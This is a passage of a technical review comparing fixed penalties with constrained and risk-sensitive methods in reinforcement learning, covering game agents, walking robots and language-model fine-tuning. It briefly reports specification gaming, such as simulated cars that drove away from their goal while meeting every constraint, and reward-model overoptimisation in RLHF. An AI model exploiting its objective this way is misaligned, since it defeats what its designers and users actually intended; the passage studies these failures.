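where K is the number of constraints and a₀ is a constant that stands for the main reward. The main reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀ = 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_K). To test this, the team required the agent never to touch the ground, which is impossible, and replaced the limit with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Without normalisation, the multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors exploded and performance collapsed. With normalisation, both stayed bounded.

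But normalisation can leave the main reward with very little weight. With five constraints, the main reward gets one sixth of the weight if all the z values equal a₀. If every z is 2 higher than a₀, its share drops to 2.6%, compared with 12% with one constraint. The main reward therefore has little effect on what an agent learns while it is still breaking several limits.

The success constraint solves this by requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. While the agent fails, the multiplier on this constraint rises and competes with the others. Reaching the goal is a rare event early in training, however, so the constraint alone gives the agent little guidance. Roy and colleagues therefore gave the main reward, which also includes small bonuses for progress, the weight

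max(λ₀, λ_success).

This bootstrap constraint gives the agent an incentive to pass through policies that break the limits on its way to a better one that meets them. The agent eventually reached the goal and met all five limits with only the plain success constraint, but it learned the task much faster with the bootstrap version. This approach keeps every limit in force, whereas MetaL may let a violation stand when a limit is too hard to meet.

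These results include all five seeds, and the same additions worked with another learning algorithm, TD3. The five requirements include the three from the penalty search, so an agent can satisfy those three and still reach the goal. But the team did not train a constrained agent on the tasks with only two or three requirements, so the comparison isn't quite direct.

### The work behind the successful run

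Counting constrained training as a single run leaves out the work of designing it. Roy and colleagues also added each behaviour's rate so far and the remaining time to the agent's observations, and trained a separate critic for every constraint. In preliminary experiments, frequent multiplier updates based on old data caused overshoot, so they settled on one update every 2,000 steps, using only data from the latest 2,000.

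The next experiments used OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, mountains and jump-pads. There the agent learned the task and met four behavioural limits in up to 50 million steps. The paper lists several changes to the settings of the Lagrangian method, although Ubisoft wrote in its own account that none were needed. The multipliers' learning rate fell from 0.03 to 0.00005, the batch for updating them grew from 2,000 to 5,000 steps, and the updates came after every step instead of every 2,000. The more frequent updates more than offset the lower learning rate, so the multipliers could move about three times as far per step as in Arena.

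A later driving project at Ubisoft shows that constraints can be misspecified too. Max Brodeur, an intern there, had seen a reward function at the company that took almost 400 lines of code, and wanted something simpler for cars that follow a path at a target speed. He set separate limits on leaving the path, driving too slowly and driving too fast. A single limit on missing the target speed would have been impossible to meet, because a car almost never drives at exactly that speed. The limits on driving too slowly and too fast also had to add up to at least 100% of the time, because a car is always either above or below its target.

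A few hours into training, the cars turned around and drove away from their destination at the right speed. They still met every constraint, because the path constraint measured only how far a car strayed to the left or right. Brodeur added a constraint on making progress along the path, and after about 20 hours of training the cars drove as intended. He changed the specification after watching the agent, just as a reward engineer would, but he didn't have to rebalance any weights. The project had no tuned reward function to compare with, so the 400 lines are only anecdotal evidence.

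### Bisection and one-shot training

Two experiments outside reinforcement learning compare the tuning effort more directly. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks while switching off some units to make the networks smaller. A penalty on active units can do this, but the designer doesn't know how large a penalty will leave, say, half the network active. The team searched by bisection, repeatedly trying the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. They needed at least six complete training runs to get within 1 percentage point of the target, even though they had deliberately picked a starting range that contained the answer.

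Ramirez and colleagues repeated the search and published each step.

| Training | Penalty | Share of network active |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of range | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| Upper end of range | 1 | 25.3% |
| Bisection 1 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| Bisection 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| Bisection 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| Bisection 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| Bisection 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

That makes five bisection steps, or seven trainings including the two that tested the ends of the range. A constrained method can reach the target in one. A penalised training took 8.17 minutes and a constrained one 8.30, so the whole search took about 57 minutes instead of eight. The eight minutes exclude any trainings spent choosing the multiplier's step size. Precision also mattered little here, because all seven networks classified more than 99.9% of their training images correctly, including the one with a quarter of its units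 active.

Bisection works less well when the result barely responds to the penalty and then jumps. In a larger image classifier, more than 80% of the network stayed active as the penalty rose through several orders of magnitude, and then the active share fell below 40%. The constrained method hit its targets over a wide range. It also handled a network with 48 limits, one for each layer. For limits between 30% and 90%, the overall active share came out 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points above the limit.

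Gallego-Posada and colleagues also had to do some design work. They reset a multiplier to zero as soon as its limit was met, because the built-up penalty would otherwise have removed too much of the network. For the larger networks, they raised the learning rate of the switches from 0.1 to 6 and stopped another term in the objective from turning units off. The higher learning rate also helped the networks trained with penalties, so their earlier failures were partly due to bad training settings.

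### A wide range of step sizes

In the other experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on two equal-sized groups of points and required it to put at least 70% of all points in class 0. This forces it to mislabel at least a fifth of the points, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. They tried the same 20 values as penalties and as step sizes for a multiplier. The table gives the share of points in class 0 for some of these values.

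| Value | Used as a penalty | Used as a multiplier step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.75% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 49.75% | 70% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 70% |
| 2.15 | 76% | 69.75% |
| 4.6 | 99.75% | 70% |
| 100 | 100% | 69.75% |

Only one penalty, 2.15, gave a useful compromise, with 74% accuracy. Smaller penalties had almost no effect, and larger ones put nearly every point in class 0. By contrast, all 15 step sizes from 0.00215 to 100 gave a share within 0.25 percentage points of 70% and about 80% accuracy.

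By a rough calculation, the smallest step sizes failed because training ended before the multiplier could reach the right weight, which the penalty results suggest is just under 2.15. The classifier starts about 20 percentage points short of its target, so in 10,000 updates a step size of 0.001 can raise the multiplier to at most 0.001 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 2, and smaller step sizes raise it less. A step size therefore only has to be large enough for the length of the training, whereas a penalty has to be almost exactly right.

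The test is somewhat unfair to penalties. The share of points in class 0 changes in jumps, so an algorithm can't follow its slope. Both methods therefore trained the classifier on a smooth approximation, but only the multiplier could respond to the true share. An engineer would also try more than 20 evenly spaced penalties. The share rose from 50.5% to 76% between penalties of 1 and 2.15, so a few more training runs in between, at about five seconds each, might have found a good value.

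The bigger problem is that these results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. In both experiments, the computer can measure the constraint accurately after every small update. In reinforcement learning, cost estimates are noisy and the policy responds slowly to a new multiplier, so a bad step size is more likely to cause oscillation. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), a comparison of safe learning methods, found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate on simulated driving tasks. The paper's own method, USL, instead uses a penalty factor that, like κ in P3O, only had to be large enough.

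### What the advocates of constraints concede

Ramirez and colleagues grant that fixed penalties are practical. Adding a penalty leaves an ordinary objective that standard software can optimise, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. A constrained method needs more specialised code, has extra settings and may be less stable. They would like constrained methods to become as routine as Adam, the optimiser most people use for neural networks without much thought.

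They also concede that a penalty can describe the problem more accurately. If a designer simply wants the robot to cross fewer wet tiles, nothing in the hospital corresponds to a limit of exactly one, and the work of choosing that limit would be wasted. Even a model that meets its limit in training may break it on new data. A delivery robot trained on last year's floor plan could cross more wet tiles after a renovation, so someone has to test it again.

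They answer that none of this justifies replacing a firm requirement with a penalty. Difficult training is a reason to improve constrained methods, and penalties don't generalise to new data any better. They add that a bad penalty can change which problem is being solved, whereas a bad step size only gives a poor solution to the intended one. That difference is real, but it doesn't save the designer much checking, because either mistake can leave the robot driving through too much water, and the designer has to measure the cost to find out. The practical advantage of constrained training has to come from there being more good step sizes than good penalties.

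### Counting the choices

A sceptic could say that constrained training only moves the work from weights to costs, limits and multiplier settings, and that the results still vary by seed. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this sort of tuning. The researchers tried three learning rates for each method, using the same rate for the policy, the critics and the multiplier to save computation. They then tried several cost limits to find the best balance of safety and performance, and found that setting the limit too low could hurt performance without making the agent safer. Finally, they adjusted a damping setting for two of the methods.

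But a designer who uses penalties needs most of the same information. Roy and colleagues could tell that 343 policies were unusable only because they had already decided how much contact with lava and how many failures were acceptable. The two approaches compare as follows for the five requirements they set in Arena.

| What the designer supplies | Fixed penalties | Constrained agent |
|---|---|---|
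| Test for each behaviour | 5 | 5 |
| Acceptable rate for each behaviour | 5, to judge the policy | 5, as limits |
| Acceptable success rate | 1, to judge the policy | 1, as a limit |
| Penalty weights | 5 | 0 |
| Main multiplier settings | 0 | 4 |

The multiplier settings are the learning rate, the starting value, the time between updates and the batch size. By this count, the designer has to search for five numbers with penalties and four with constraints, so constraints are only slightly less work. With ten requirements, penalties would need ten numbers and constraints would still need four, because all the multipliers share the same settings. With one requirement, the penalty would need one number and the constraint four, so the penalty would probably be less work. The marker task fits this, since any of seven weights met its only requirement.

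A Lagrangian method saves work mainly by correcting the weights within a single training run. An engineer can do the multiplier update by hand instead, by training once, raising the weights on the requirements that the agent breaks, lowering the others and training again. This could take dozens of runs, but not thousands. A grid search can take far more, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of weights. Seven values for each of five weights make 16,807 combinations, or about 50 billion steps at 3 million steps per run. Comparing constrained training with a grid search therefore exaggerates the advantage of constraints, since nobody has to search that way.

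A limit is also easier to reuse than a weight, because it has units. When Roy and colleagues moved from Arena to OpenWorld, they kept the limits for looking away from the marker (10%), being off the ground (40%) and running low on energy (1%). They tightened the limit for lava from 1% to 0.1% and lowered the required success rate from 99% to 80%. The multiplier's learning rate, which doesn't describe behavior, changed by a factor of 600, so training settings may need retuning even when the limits are reused.

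### No comparison with equal budgets

No published study appears to give fixed penalties and constrained methods the same number of tuning runs on the same reinforcement learning task. The best-known early comparison, in the 2017 paper on CPO, tried only three penalty weights. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compares learned multipliers with a few fixed ones and concludes that learning them removes the effort of manual tuning. The learned multipliers had the fewest violations, but the paper tested too few fixed values to show how well a carefully tuned one would have done.

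*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar comparison for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. On a simulated drone task, agents trained with fixed multipliers tended to ignore the cost or give up too much reward, while the paper's adaptive method balanced the two better under three different limits. But the adaptive method selects from a list of candidate multipliers, so the designer still has to decide which ones to include.

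Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) came closest to treating the methods equally. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, they chose every method's settings by grid search. On a simulated walking robot, the tuned fixed penalty kept violations about as rare as CRPO did, and much rarer than a method with learned multipliers did. This is a good result for penalties, but a grid search for each method doesn't guarantee the same number of training runs for each, and the task had only two requirements, both about keeping the body level.

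Spoor and colleagues searched for the best fixed penalty weight but did not tune the multiplier updates, so their comparison favoured penalties. Even so, the fixed weight rarely performed better. This is the best evidence that a multiplier can reduce tuning in reinforcement learning, although the multiplier's settings drew on years of earlier research and each task had only one constraint.

A fair test would count every training run. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) does this for rewards written by language models, training an agent on each candidate reward for the same fixed time and counting each run as one unit of a limited budget. A comparison could have one team of engineers use penalties and another use constraints, with the same budget and the same required rates, and then retrain both final designs with new seeds. The constrained team's count would have to include any runs with unsuccessful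 multiplier settings and runs like the one in which Brodeur's cars drove the wrong way.

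## On which robots and control systems have constraints or risk measures done better than reward terms?

Most of the successes are on walking robots, which engineers usually train in a simulator before copying the policy to the real machine. The reward often has ten or more terms, several of which stand in for requirements such as a torque limit. Constraints have replaced most of these terms on several robots that walk well. There is much less evidence that constraints beat a carefully tuned reward, because most studies compare their method with other constrained methods or with rewards that nobody tuned for the task.

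### Eleven limits and three reward terms

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers in simulation for seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, six with four legs and one, Atlas, with two. The robots had to follow speed and turning commands over hills, steps and stairs. Five earlier controllers for walking robots each used 7 to 16 reward terms. Kim, Oh and colleagues used three, for following the command, using little torque and acting smoothly, and turned the other requirements into 11 constraints of two types.

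A probabilistic constraint limits how often something happens, using an indicator cost like the ones for Ubisoft's game agents. For example, parts of the robot other than its feet may touch the ground on at most 2.5% of time steps. An average constraint limits the mean of a physical quantity. On most of the robots, the feet may slide at no more than 0.2 metres per second on average while touching the ground, and must rise at least 7 cm when they swing.

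The optimiser is a modified version of IPO, the barrier method. IPO needs a feasible starting policy, but an untrained robot breaks several limits at once. Before each update, the team therefore replaces the limit d with

max(d, C(π) + αd),

where C(π) is the current cost and α is a small constant, here 0.02 (not a risk level). If a robot's body touches the ground on 20% of steps and the limit is 2.5%, the temporary limit is 20.05%. The policy is then just inside the limit, where the barrier is steep, so the update pushes the cost down. The temporary limit follows it down until it reaches 2.5%. To save computation, a single critic network predicts all the costs.

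The team tested the policies on two real robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, which walked over stairs, loose planks and leaves with hidden obstacles. Raibo climbed a slippery slope of about 32° at 1 metre per second, roughly double the speed in earlier work. The team used about 25 minutes of recordings to check the limits on joint angle, speed and torque on the real robots.

Kim and colleagues say that the only reward coefficient they adjusted between robots was the one for torque. They scaled it by the robot's mass, then multiplied it by a factor between 0.2 (for Atlas) and 6 (for Mini-cheetah). But they also adjusted some constraints. They gave small robots lower limits for foot height, chose the range of Atlas's hip joints by watching online videos of it walking, and set two of the velocity limits after looking at training logs. These limits are easier to choose than reward weights because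 they are in units such as metres and degrees, but choosing them is still design work.

The optimiser's two settings, α and the barrier's steepness t, were the same for all seven robots. In tests on Raibo, making the barrier ten times gentler left wide safety margins but lowered the reward. The body's unwanted motion, which had a limit of 0.35, reached 0.45 when the barrier was ten times steeper and 0.44 when α was ten times larger.

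The team compared this with a reward whose 12 terms engineers had laboriously tuned for Raibo. They applied both designs to ANYmal C, a robot about twice as heavy with differently shaped legs, with no changes except automatic scaling for mass. The constrained policy followed commands about as well as on Raibo. The policy trained on the reward alone did much worse and moved its joints far from their normal posture. One of the 12 terms had prevented this on Raibo, but it was too weak for ANYmal C.

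This is a fair test of how well a design carries over to a new robot, but it doesn't show which design is better after tuning. The team grants that suitable reward coefficients could produce similar controllers, but argues that finding them takes more trial and error. Changing a limit can be enough to produce a new behaviour. For example, the real robot learned to crawl under an obstacle after the team changed the allowed ranges for its body height and hip joints.

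### Taking away future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, introduced a simpler method, Constraints as Terminations. When the robot breaks a limit, the learning algorithm treats the episode as if it had ended with some probability δ, although the simulated robot keeps moving. The reward for that step and all later rewards are therefore multiplied by 1 − δ. For each constraint i, the algorithm computes

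pᵢ × min(1, violation / vᵢ),

and δ is the largest of these numbers. Here vᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violation, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability that the designer allows for that constraint.

The robot in this study, the four-legged Solo-12, should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque at any joint. Suppose it applies 4 newton-metres when the largest recent violation is 2 newton-metres above the limit and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its reward from that step on. Once the largest recent violation shrinks to 1 newton-metre, applying the same torque reduces that reward by a quarter.

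The method needs no multiplier because the penalty is a share of the reward still to come. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the penalty also grows tenfold and the best policy stays the same. The penalty also grows as the robot improves at its task, because the robot then has more reward to lose. A fixed penalty would have to be adjusted by hand in both cases.

However, the rewards must never be negative, or the robot could gain by breaking a limit, since this would reduce its future losses. *SoloParkour* (2024), which used the method on a camera-guided robot, therefore added a bonus of 0.5 at every step and set any negative total to zero.

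The designer has to choose pᵢ instead of a multiplier's settings. Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ to 1 for knee and body collisions and for hard footfalls. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore at first. These values covered more than 60 separate limits. But pᵢ is in one respect more like a penalty weight than a cost limit, because nothing in the formula sets how often the robot may exceed 3 newton-metres. The designer only finds out how often it does so after training.

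The team tested three versions on a real course with stairs (climbed forwards and sideways), a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. They trained each version with four seeds and made ten attempts at each obstacle per seed.

| Version | Successful attempts | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for following the command | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Following the command as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
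| As the first, with posture limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The first two versions enforced the posture limits only on flat ground. Keeping the body level produces a natural walk there, but a robot has to tilt to climb. The robot's map of the obstacles came from motion-capture cameras, so the experiment did not test whether it could perceive them by itself.

In simulation, the method earned more reward than a version of P3O (683 compared with 593) and exceeded the torque limit less often (0.5% of the time compared with 8%). But when the team set every pᵢ to 1, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so loses all its reward from the start.

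The study shows that a few changed lines of code can handle dozens of limits on a real robot. It does not show that this works better than reward engineering, because it did not include a policy trained on a conventional reward with many terms.

### A robot with no reward

In the second version of the Solo-12 controller, even the task was a constraint. Researchers at Sony took this idea further. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set the reward to zero and trained a robot on constraints alone. They write each requirement as a function gₘ whose expected sum must be at least zero, for example the allowed error minus the actual error. With no reward, the Lagrangian reduces to

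λ₁G₁ + λ₂G₂ + … + λ_M G_M,

where Gₘ is the expected discounted sum of gₘ. This is an ordinary weighted reward whose weights are the multipliers. They start at zero, and the usual update then shifts weight toward the requirements that the robot is not yet meeting.

The robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels. Its task was to stand up from an arbitrary pose. At the last step, the hip angles had to be within 0.001 radians of their targets, the leg positions within a millimetre, and the body level. During the episode, it was not supposed to fall, touch the floor with its body or swing a hip faster than 2 radians per second. An earlier reward for standing up had penalised the pose at every step, although only the final pose matters.

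The multipliers changed as intended. The weight on falling settled early, once the robot had learned not to fall. The weight on tilt rose until the robot could end up level, then decreased, giving the other requirements more influence. The weights on pose, body contact and leg swing kept rising gradually because those requirements were hard to meet.

Adding the other constraints to the pose and fall constraints cut the average peak hip speed from 3.0 to 1.7 radians per second and the final tilt from several degrees to below 0.1. The final pose became slightly less accurate, and body contact, at 0.6%, didn't improve. The team admits that meeting every constraint perfectly is difficult. With an ordinary reward, a limit that no policy can meet eventually outweighs the task, but here it can only outweigh the other constraints.

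The trained policy then stood the real robot up from all 19 starting poses, including nine harder ones absent from the simulation tests. The policy needed no further training on the real robot.

None of five hand-written rewards taught the robot to stand up in simulation. Each combined a score for the pose with a penalty for falling. The best one rewarded improvements in the pose from one step to the next, which is close to potential-based shaping. To keep the comparison fair, the team trained the constrained policy with only the pose and fall constraints. But they report no search over weights for the five rewards and do not claim that no reward could work. The failure of five reasonable guesses is weaker evidence than a failed search would be.

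Even without a reward, the team had to tune the multipliers' step size (0.1) and how often to update them (every 5,000 steps). Results also depended on the learning algorithm. Their version of SAC, whose critic learns the distribution of returns, learned fastest, and ordinary SAC with multipliers caught up later. PPO with multipliers and Constraints as Terminations both failed. The failure of Constraints as Terminations is unsurprising, because it discourages violations by taking away later reward, and a constraint on the last step has no later reward to take away.

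Ishihara and colleagues expect the approach to be less useful for tasks such as walking as fast as possible, which have no natural target. They suggest combining constraints with a reward for these tasks.

### Caution that an operator can change

The risk-sensitive studies keep the reward terms and change how the algorithm weighs good and bad outcomes. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal with a version of PPO whose critic predicts the distribution of the return. For most of their experiments they used the Wang risk measure, which averages all the returns but gives the worst fraction τ a total weight of

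N(N⁻¹(τ) + q).

N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and q sets how cautious the robot is. At q = 0 the result is the ordinary mean. At q = 1 the worst tenth of returns gets 39% of the weight and the best tenth about 1%. A negative q makes the robot seek risks. Unlike CVaR, this measure always gives the good returns some weight.

The policy takes q as an input, and q is sampled at random between −1.5 and 1.5 during training. An operator can therefore make the robot more or less cautious while it is walking, without training a new policy.

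On a simulated obstacle course, the robot walked slowly at the cautious setting and safely descended stairs with 25 cm steps on every attempt. At the bold setting, it usually fell on those stairs. But the cautious robot did not attempt to climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit, both of which lay on the shortest route. The bold robot usually got over the barrier but often crashed in the pit. The real ANYmal also behaved differently at different settings when it had to climb steps.

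The designer still needs a good reward. Schneider and colleagues started from one that others had designed for the same robot, then added a reward for staying alive and made the collision penalties depend on the force of impact. Their more complicated critic did not improve ordinary performance, which was not their aim. With risk-neutral training, their method earned an average return of 27.62, compared with 27.86 for PPO.

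They also tried two ways of making caution adjustable through the reward. The first multiplied the reward for following commands by a number between 0 and 2. The second applied the Wang measure to the reward terms, but training failed when q was below −0.25 or above 0.25. This suggests that a reward is hard to vary over a wide range, although each method was trained with only one seed.

### Choosing the caution automatically

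An operator may not know how cautious a robot should be on a given terrain. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) uses the spread of the predicted returns to estimate how risky the surroundings are, and switches policies based on that estimate.

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) instead let the robot choose its risk level by trial. They trained several policies for the four-legged Unitree Go2, each with a different risk level α, to maximise the mean return while keeping the CVaR of the return above a limit. On new terrain, the robot tries every policy once, then repeatedly picks the one with the highest average return plus an uncertainty margin, which shrinks as the robot gathers more data about that policy.

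A Lagrange multiplier enforces the CVaR limit, which moves during training. After each update, the new limit is 0.3 times the current α-quantile of returns plus 0.7 times the old limit. The quantile is never below the CVaR, so the limit tends to stay slightly above the CVaR that the policy achieves. Zeng and Dixit chose this rule to keep the constraint active. But if the policy keeps falling short of the limit, the multiplier may stay at its cap for much of training and act as a fixed weight. The reward also still had nine hand-weighted terms.

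Each policy trained on flat ground for about 15 minutes. In the training environment, the policy with α = 0.25 learned more slowly than ordinary PPO and ended with a similar return. In eight simulated environments with unfamiliar terrain, dynamics, contacts or sensor noise, the risk-aware policies had nearly twice the mean and tail performance of the other methods. The selection procedure found the best policy for an unknown terrain within two minutes.

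All the methods used the same reward and training settings, so the experiment shows that a risk constraint can make a policy trained on a given reward more robust. It did not test whether the constraint beats reward engineering, since nobody adjusted the reward or the training terrain to prepare PPO for rough ground. The trial period is also a weakness, because the robot has to test its least cautious policy on ground where it may fall.

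### What the successful cases share

| Study | Reward that remains | Other settings chosen by hand | Reward-only comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3 terms | α, t | 12 terms tuned for Raibo |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | command following | highest termination probabilities | none |
| Ishihara and colleagues | none | multiplier step size and update interval | 5 rewards, no reported search |
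| Schneider and colleagues | full tuned reward | range of q | 2 adjustable rewards, one seed |
| Zeng and Dixit | 9 terms | risk levels, step sizes, cap on λ | the same reward without a risk constraint |

Most requirements in the three constraint studies were physical quantities that a simulator can measure exactly, such as torque, height or contact with the ground. Some limits came from the robot's specifications. A designer who wants the robot to walk "naturally" still has to work out which measurements capture this, and a reasonable choice can fail on different terrain, as the posture limits did when they ruined Solo-12's climbing.

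Every team also trained in simulation, where a fall does no damage, so the constraint studies let policies violate the constraints early in training. Kim and colleagues temporarily relaxed the limits, Chane-Sane and colleagues started with low termination probabilities, and Ishihara and colleagues started the multipliers at zero and the robot close to its upright pose. We can therefore infer little from these successes about robots that have to learn safely in the real world.

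The robots trained with constraints had to meet many requirements at once, which is when good weights are hardest to find by hand. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's tuned fixed penalty matched CRPO on a simulated walking robot with only two requirements. The industrial evidence is even weaker, because the power plant study compared its learned multipliers with only a few fixed weights.

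## How are constraints and risk measures used in training language models?

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of one). An episode is one response to a prompt. No simple formula can measure how good a response is, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model only approximates human judgment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human judges and found that optimising a learned reward model too far can lower the gold-standard score.

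### A price or a limit on drift

To guard against this, developers penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point. In an early OpenAI paper, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a policy π on the reward

r(x, y) − w log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score and ρ the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, which gives the KL penalty its name. If w stays constant, it is a fixed penalty, like the price of a wet tile.

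The effect of a given w depends on the scale of the reward. In theory, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/w) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving w. Suppose the starting model is polite in 10% of its responses, and politeness earns 1 point. At w = 0.5, the best policy is polite 45% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.41. At w = 0.25, it is polite 86% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1.58.

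Ziegler and colleagues standardised the reward model's scores, but runs with the same w and different seeds still sometimes ended at quite different divergences. To make runs comparable, they set a target divergence in some experiments and adjusted w during training:

e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2
w ← w(1 + 0.1e).

This turns the penalty into a constraint, because the designer chooses the divergence and the algorithm finds the penalty weight w that produces it. The rule is close to the usual multiplier update on a logarithmic scale. Each update changes w by at most 2%, so doubling w takes at least 35 updates.

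An adaptive penalty can also adjust too late. In a PPO run described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had drifted so far that the KL term outweighed everything else.

### Separate models for help and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) constrained harmful content in *Safe RLHF*. Their crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

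The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones, so zero is a natural limit. The team wanted every response to score below zero but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin d. They combined the reward and cost scores using a Lagrange multiplier.

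The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds, collecting new comparisons and retraining both scoring models each time. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that provoked harmful answers. The share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53% to 2.45%, and helpfulness rose too. These improvements came from the whole procedure, including the new data, and not only from the multiplier.

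A separate comparison, judged by GPT-4, tested the multiplier against seven fixed weights on the cost. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 were too low and weights of 5, 10 and 100 were too high, so the model improved on one goal but got worse on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two goals better but still did worse than the multiplier.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images. It updates the logarithm of λ by a step proportional to λ times the measured cost. A given violation therefore changes λ roughly 100 times less at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 1, so the starting value is important. The designer still has to set the weights on the KL penalty and an extra training loss by hand.

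### Finding the multiplier before training

In theory, one of the fixed weights should have matched the multiplier. Without a KL penalty, several policies can tie at the best multiplier, as in the two-state world. With one, each λ has exactly one best policy, so training with the right fixed weight solves the constrained problem. (This assumes that training finds the best policy, which a neural network only approximates.)

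The KL penalty also lets a designer calculate the right cost weight λ in advance, because the best policy is a reweighted version of the starting model. The designer can sample responses from the starting model, score them for reward r and cost c, and weight each by exp((r − λc)/w). The right λ makes the weighted average cost equal to the limit. The table shows this for one prompt with three possible responses, w = 1 and a limit of 5% harmful responses.

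| Response | Reward | Harmful | Starting share | Share at λ = 0 | Share at λ = 3.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | no | 30% | 8% | 21% |
| Careful answer | 1 | no | 40% | 30% | 74% |
| Harmful answer | 2 | yes | 30% | 62% | 5% |

The designer can then train once, with a fixed weight of 3.41. The calculation becomes unreliable when w is small, because a few high-scoring responses then largely determine the result. It also cannot account for good responses that were not sampled.

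The gap that Dai and colleagues found may therefore come from their coarse grid of weights, which had nothing between 2 and 5, or from training that did not reach the optimum. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty for this kind of constraint.

### Rewards with a ceiling

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied the constraint to the reward itself. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human ratings. When they maximised either reward alone, this average rose at first and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point.

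One of their methods keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. This reverses the roles in the adaptive KL penalty, where the reward is the objective and the divergence has a target. Because the constraint is an equality, its multiplier can become negative and lower a reward that exceeds its proxy point.

Finding the proxy points requires a lot of training and evaluation. The team trained five seeds for each reward and repeatedly measured true quality during training. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two separate turning points. The team had to fit a surface to all the runs to find that pair. A second method searches for the points within a single run but still needs the quality measurements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*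 (2025), which used the method as a baseline, repeated the search several times and kept the most cautious result.

Moskovitz and colleagues argue that different rewards stop being useful at different times, so no single stopping point suits them all. This limits what a designer can achieve by measuring true quality during training and stopping when it starts to fall.

### Constraints in GRPO

Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this division can interfere with a Lagrange multiplier.

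Suppose a model writes four answers, all of them wrong, and one also breaks a format rule. If the algorithm combines reward and cost before normalizing, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and −λ. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so the answer that breaks the rule gets an advantage of −1.73 whether λ is 0.01 or 10. In general, the effective weight on a cost is λ times the standard deviation of that cost, divided by the standard deviation of the combined score, so changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights on the reward and any other costs.

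Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each cost separately, then combine them using the multipliers. In the example, the advantage becomes −1.73λ. They also use the indicator costs and normalised multipliers from the Ubisoft work, which Girgis co-wrote. They tested both orders on a small grid with lava and a battery, where each violation rate had a limit of 1%. Combining before standardising, the usual order, pushed both rates to nearly zero even though the multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the agent used more of the violations it was allowed, and the rates rose toward their limits.

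The separate version introduces its own distortion by penalizing a violation less when it is more common within its group. If one answer in a group of 16 breaks a rule, it gets a cost advantage of 3.87, but if eight do, each gets only 1. If every answer breaks the rule, the cost gives no signal. The paper acknowledges that the method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

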